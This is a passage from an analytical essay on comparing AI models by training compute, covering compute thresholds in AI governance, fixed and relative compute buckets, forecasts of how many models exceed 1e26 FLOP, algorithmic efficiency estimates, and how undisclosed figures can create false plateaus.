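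Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 both came out in February 2025. Anthropic says Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 1e26, and the hardware evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 was above it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored higher on both scales, although it had the benefit of reasoning at length before answering.

Losses from different developers are not comparable as published. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Developers also split text into tokens differently. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each 50%, the word has the same probability, but the loss per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses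 many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's per-token loss. A developer can also change its own method over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a new way of splitting text introduced with GPT-4o.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, arguing that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They wanted regulators to use compute only to select models for evaluation, and to base safety measures on the results. A threshold used this way doesn't have to rank models correctly, because a harmless model above it would go through some unnecessary testing and be found harmless.

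The alternatives also become available later than compute. A developer can plan a run's compute before starting it, but can measure the loss only once pretraining is under way and the capability score only after post-training. Kaplan adds that, because customers don't pay for low loss, a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining.

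Sara Hooker objected the same year, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Setting a fixed threshold requires predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and Hooker argued that people have a poor record of doing so. Better data, post-training and extra computation at the time of use can all improve a model with little or no additional training compute. The most damaging error for a first filter is to miss a dangerous model, because a model below the threshold never reaches the evaluation that would reveal the danger.

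Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, made the related argument that rules based on pretraining scale are a poor fit for models that gain capability by reasoning when they are used. The o1 and o3 scores support this. Caputo's suggestion that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" is less well supported, since Cotra and Denain found OpenAI's loss falling about seven times faster from early 2026 than before.

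Kaplan's account strengthens Hooker's argument. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has made total training compute a much weaker indicator of capability than loss, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in one run. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the DeepSeek comparison also supports it and doesn't depend on Anthropic's word.

Other evidence supports Heim and Koessler. Before reasoning models, Epoch AI could estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores to within a factor of 2.2 on average, which would be impossible if compute and scores were only loosely related. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had both the highest compute estimate and the highest public index score. Efficiency gains reduce the need for compute but don't remove it. Nesov, replying to backslashN, supposed that Claude Fable 5 had taken 3e26 FLOP and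 that newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, in which case matching it would still take 1e26 FLOP.

The later evidence is a stronger argument against the 1e26 threshold than against using compute as a first filter. A first filter that misses some of the leading models is failing, whatever its practical advantages, and a lower threshold would miss fewer. Buckets are much less reliable as a measure of capability. The DeepSeek and Llama figures show that efficiency can cancel out a difference of one bucket between models of the same year. A difference of two or more buckets is stronger evidence of a difference in capability, because the developer with less compute would need an efficiency advantage of well over tenfold, and usually closer to a hundredfold, to match the other.

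### Rules for a fair comparison

1. Give the number of models without a figure beside each developer's rank, and mark the ranks that those models could change.
2. Compare each developer's largest run, or flagships released within a few months of each other. A total rewards a developer for having more of its models estimated.
3. Apply one counting rule to every developer. If one total includes reinforcement learning and another doesn't, show the pretraining figures separately.
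4. When comparing efficiency, leave out compute figures imputed from benchmark scores.
5. Take capability scores from one tester using the same settings, report coding, mathematics and other skills separately, and treat overlapping intervals as a tie.
6. Compare losses only when the test text and the method of splitting it into tokens are the same.
7. In country tables, state where each multinational company's models count, and check whether moving them changes the order.

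## Comparing models from different years

The largest training runs keep growing while a bucket's edges stay fixed, so the same label describes a different kind of model each year. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its estimated 2.1e25 FLOP was the highest figure for any model and about twice the edge at 1e25. In Epoch AI's list, the only other 2023 models above that edge are GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By mid-2025 the list had 33 models above it, including one from the Saudi oil company Aramco. GPT-6 Astra was trained with 94 times as much compute as the edge value, so a model that barely passes 1e25 today is almost two powers of ten below the largest model.

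If the training compute of the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, it takes ln 10 / ln g years to cross a bucket that spans one power of ten. Our World in Data gives 4.3-fold annual growth for notable models, so crossing a bucket takes 1.58 years, or about 19 months. Epoch AI gives fivefold annual growth for leading language models, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That interval corresponds to 15 to 20 months. A table that covers three years of releases therefore spans about two buckets of growth at the frontier.

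In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues forecast that, with fourfold growth, the top models would pass 1e26 during 2024 and would use more than 1,000 times the training compute of a 1e24 model by 2026. The forecast held up fairly well. Grok-3 passed 1e26 slightly late, in February 2025, and GPT-6 Astra used 940 times the training compute of a 1e24 model.

### Counts and forecasts above each edge

The number of models above a fixed edge rises quickly once the frontier has moved past it. These are Epoch AI's own counts:

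| Date of count | Edge | Models | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 1e23 | 81, plus 86 unconfirmed | Known compute, plus models that may have passed the edge |
| October 2024 | 1e23 | 127, plus 94 unconfirmed | The same |
| May 2025 | 1e23 | At least 324 | All models likely to be above the edge |
| Mid-2025 | 1e25 | 33, plus 22 not ruled out | Publicly disclosed models |
| Mid-2025 | 1e26 | 2 | Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 |

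The inclusion rule matters as much as the date. Of the 324 models in the May 2025 count, only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the count above 1e26 in four steps:

1. Project the largest training run of each year from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run.
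2. Take the spread of model sizes relative to the largest run from 2010 to 2024, and adjust it for the number of models expected near the top.
3. Project how many notable models developers will publish each year.
4. Draw that many models at random from the spread and count those above the edge.

The median scenario continues past trends, with the compute used in the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models with a compute estimate growing 18% a year. The conservative scenario assumes that spending levels off and that only one or two developers keep up. The aggressive scenario assumes that investors expect widespread automation and that many companies train very large models.

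| Models above 1e26 by the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI tested a simpler version of the method on past data. With data up to 2022, the predictions for 2024 were off by an average of five models across four high thresholds. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. That is reasonable, but an error of five is large when the true count is still below ten.

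Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected 45 to 148 models above 1e26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. They forecast the total compute available for training, then used past patterns to divide it among models of different sizes. Epoch AI's median scenario reaches about 80 such models at the start of 2028, nearly a year sooner. Kumar and Manning also projected 103 to 306 models above 1e25 by the end of 2028.

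The number of known models above 1e26 is far below both forecasts. Two were on the mid-2025 list, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra also have estimates above that level, and GPT-4.5 probably belongs there too. That makes five, though Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 are doubtful. The higher forecast is about 30 such models by the start of 2027, and even the conservative scenario has twice the known number.

The count of five is incomplete because the itemised list ends in mid-2025. Epoch AI also projected only the number of models with a compute estimate, and assumed that this number would keep growing. If developers trained 30 models above 1e26 but disclosed too little for outsiders to estimate most of them, the known count would still fall short of the projection. However, McCandlish's statement about the Claude models suggests that anyone who assumed every leading model of 2026 was above 1e26 would have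 counted too many. The true number is probably higher than five, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether the median projection was too high.

### Relative buckets

The boundaries of a relative bucket rise as the largest training run grows. If C is a model's training compute and M is the largest training run up to its release, the model's distance from the frontier is log10(M / C). A model with a distance of one or less is within a factor of ten of the largest run. GPT-4 had a distance of zero when it came out, but a new model with the same compute would now have a distance of 1.65.

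Kumar and Manning expected 14 to 16 models each year from 2025 to 2028 to fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run, while the yearly number above a fixed compute threshold kept rising. Epoch AI used almost the same definition but found a historical median of three notable models a year and projected 11 for 2030. In both forecasts, the number of models near the largest run should stay small, but the range of 14 to 16 is less certain than it looks.

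A relative class can also be defined by rank. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) labels a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top ten at release. In April 2025 Epoch AI described the label as covering the top five, and its changelog for 2 May 2025 mentions a clarified criterion. Epoch AI's fivefold growth rate still refers to the top five. Anyone comparing "frontier" models from two downloads of the data should check which definition applied to each.

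Ranks don't show the size of the gaps between models. If one company trained a model with twenty times the compute of any other, nine other models would still be in the top ten, although none would be within a factor of ten of the leader. But ranks are less sensitive to a wrong figure at the top. Halving the estimate for GPT-6 Astra would put it just behind Grok 4 but leave both in the top ten.

If buckets are based on distance from the largest run, an error in the largest figure can move every other model, whereas an error in a fixed bucket system affects only the model it belongs to. Epoch AI estimates 3.4e25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.6e26 for Grok-3, which came out a week earlier. The ratio is 13.5, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls outside the top class, which covers models within a factor of ten of the largest run. It would be inside if Grok-3 had taken 3.4e26 or less. Given the "Confident"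 label on Grok-3's estimate, the chance of that is about one in three, even if the Claude figure is exact.

An undisclosed run causes the same problem. In early 2026 the largest known run was Grok 4, at about 5e26, so the top class began at 5e25. If a company had secretly completed a run of 3e27 by then, the class should have begun at 3e26, and every model between those two values would have been placed one class too high. Companies also have unreleased models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss chart includes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. One of them could have used more training compute than any public model.

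A relative class is best given alongside the fixed bucket. An entry such as "1e25 to 1e26; 13.5 times less than Grok-3 (4.6e26)" lets a later reader redo the comparison if Grok-3's figure changes.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic efficiency improves over time, so a 2023 model and a 2026 model in the same bucket are unlikely to be equally capable. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the knowledge test MMLU in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% in December 2024 with an estimated 6.4 times less compute. This suggests that efficiency improved roughly 2.9-fold a year over those 21 months. The 90% range for GPT-4's compute puts the rate between 1.7-fold and 4.4-fold a year, and a different test could give a different rate.

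Published estimates vary about as widely. Epoch AI reports a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* refers to a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year, and warns that a fixed threshold would miss capable new models while still covering older, inefficient ones. The range makes a large difference after a few years:

| Yearly gain | Gain over three years | Compute to match GPT-4 in 2026 | Bucket |
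|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.8-fold | 3.6e24 | 1e24 to 1e25 |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 7.8e23 | 1e23 to 1e24 |
| 5.3-fold | 149-fold | 1.4e23 | 1e23 to 1e24 |

Much higher estimates come from studies of "catch-up" progress, which measure how much less compute later developers need to match a test score that someone has already reached. One analysis grouped models by their score on an index from Artificial Analysis and measured how fast the lowest compute in each group fell. The median fall was about 16-fold a year, and the weighted mean was nearly 60-fold. Groups ranged from almost no change to a fall of more than 19,000-fold a year, and a critic took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

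The critic suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 accounted for the result, because both are widely thought to have used compute inefficiently. Removing them lowered the mean to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection, but others remain. Newer developers may train their models specifically for the tests, test questions may leak into training data, and reasoning models' scores also reflect computation at the time of use. A 16-fold gain every year for three years would mean matching GPT-4 with about a sixtieth of GPT-3's training compute. That is hard to believe for general ability, even if a small model can match GPT-4's score on one test.

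Missing figures for closed models can bias a catch-up estimate in either direction. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok-3's level first and may have used less compute, but it was left out because it had no usable compute estimate. Grok-3 became the starting point instead, so the later fall in compute may have looked steeper than it was. The critic expected missing models to make progress look too slow in most cases, which happens when the missing models are later and more efficient, such as the 2026 Claude models that took less than 1e26 FLOP. Recent closed models are the most likely to lack a figure, so the bias toward slower progress may now be the larger one, but nobody can measure it without the figures.

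A developer can measure its own progress more directly, because it knows how its older methods scale. In an example from Davidson with invented numbers, a company trains one model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 to match the newer model, the efficiency gain is about 3.3-fold. But some methods help more in large runs. If the company used its 2026 methods with only 1e25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might need just 2.5e25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5-fold. Because the gain depends on scale, no single rate can convert compute from one year to another for every size of model.

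### Successors with less compute

GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5 but used less training compute, so a successor isn't always in a higher bucket. The figure for GPT-4.5 is an upper bound for GPT-5 but doesn't determine GPT-5's bucket. If GPT-4.5 took 2.6e26, as the hardware evidence suggests, GPT-5 could be above or below 1e26. If GPT-4.5 took only the listed 6.4e25, GPT-5 must be below 1e26.

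Estimating GPT-5's training compute from the general trend would have given a figure more than twice the upper bound. At fivefold yearly growth, compute increases by a factor of 2.2 in six months, which turns 2.6e26 into 5.8e26. Version numbers are no more reliable. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov thought that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 might have used less compute than Opus 4.8.

OpenAI had a practical reason not to keep scaling up. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company had about 500,000 chips and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. Such a run would probably have occupied around half its chips for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and serving users. Josh You said that doing this "would be pretty irresponsible".

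### False plateaus

The highest known compute figure has grown much more slowly since early 2025. From GPT-4 to Grok-3, it rose 22-fold in 23 months, or fivefold a year. From Grok-3 to GPT-6 Astra, it only doubled in 19 months; at the long-term rate, it would have grown tenfold. The slowdown could be real, but missing figures can produce the same pattern.

Suppose three companies each train one model a year, using five times as much compute each time, and each company is a year behind the one ahead of it. All three publish their compute figures in 2023 and 2024. The leader stops publishing in 2025, and the second-place company stops in 2026.

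| Year | Largest run | Second | Third | Highest known figure | Geometric mean of known figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2e25 | 4e24 | 8e23 | 2e25 | 4e24 |
| 2024 | 1e26 | 2e25 | 4e24 | 1e26 | 2e25 |
| 2025 | 5e26 (withheld) | 1e26 | 2e25 | 1e26 | 4.5e25 |
| 2026 | 2.5e27 (withheld) | 5e26 (withheld) | 1e26 | 1e26 | 1e26 |

The highest known training compute figure stays at 1e26 for three years, while the largest run grows 25-fold. The mean of the known figures still rises, but only 2.2-fold a year after 2024. Six models reach 1e26 or more, but outsiders know of only three.

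The plateau lasts only as long as disclosure keeps getting worse. If only the leader had stopped publishing, the highest known figure would have been 5e26 in 2026. Growth would have paused for a year and then resumed at the old rate, one year behind the true maximum. The apparent yearly growth rate is the true rate multiplied by the factor by which s changes each year, where s is the highest known figure divided by the true maximum. In the example, s falls fivefold each year from 2025, which cancels the fivefold growth.

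Disclosure of training compute for the leading models has been getting worse. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, describes a timeline of these models in which no developer reported a compute figure directly, and almost none of the models from the past year has even a rough estimate. A chart may not show that figures are missing. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates, which can never fall, so the line stays flat if the newest models have no figures.

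Hardware data offer a partial check because they don't depend on disclosures about any one model, and they support both explanations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also finds that leading training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. At that rate, for training compute to grow fivefold a year, the largest run would need about 3.6 times as much computing power as the year before. That would take up a growing share of the world's chips, so a real slowdown is plausible. Longer runs can't make up the difference for much longer, since Epoch AI expects training time to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

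But much larger runs are already possible. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, has a data centre in Memphis with the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, it could complete a run of 1e27 FLOP in about 19 days. The two estimates are also uncertain. Even if both deserved the "Confident" label, the 90% range for the change from Grok-3 to GPT-6 Astra would run from a fall of more than half to a 9.7-fold rise, which almost reaches the trend. The slowdown is probably partly real, given GPT-5 and the limits on chips, but we can't tell how large it is from the known figures.

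Mistaking a false plateau in training compute for a real one also distorts estimates of algorithmic progress. If compute has barely grown, better methods must explain most of the recent rise in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but compute explains more of it if companies have expanded their largest runs without disclosing it. Ritchie argues that the difference affects forecasts, because chip factories, data centres and power grids limit growth in compute, while better methods face fewer such limits. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that companies should have to publish the figures, which they already track.

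### Why a count needs a date

New evidence can change the count for a past year. If Epoch AI raised its figure for GPT-4.5 from 6.4e25 to the hardware estimate of 2.6e26, the number of models above 1e26 in mid-2025 would rise from two to three. If it then lowered its figure for Claude Opus 4 below 1e26, the count would return to two.

Data for recent years are also incomplete, partly because a model may qualify as notable only after researchers have cited it 1,000 times, which can take years. In May 2025, Epoch AI noted that the yearly number of notable models with a compute figure had fallen slightly since 2021. It thought this was mostly a gap in coverage. A copy of the database from a year before also showed a fall in the number of notable models, but that fall began in an earlier year. A real decline would have started in the same year in both copies.

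Some published counts conflict for no obvious reason. The summary of the April 2024 article by Rahman and colleagues gives 11 models above 1e23 FLOP in 2020, while the main text gives two. Including earlier models doesn't explain the difference, because the article names only two from before 2020.

Epoch AI updates its data file daily, so a count needs both the download date and the period it covers, as in "two models above 1e26 by mid-2025, in the list as of November 2026". For a trend, it is best to take every year's count from the same download and to show how many models from each year have no compute figure.
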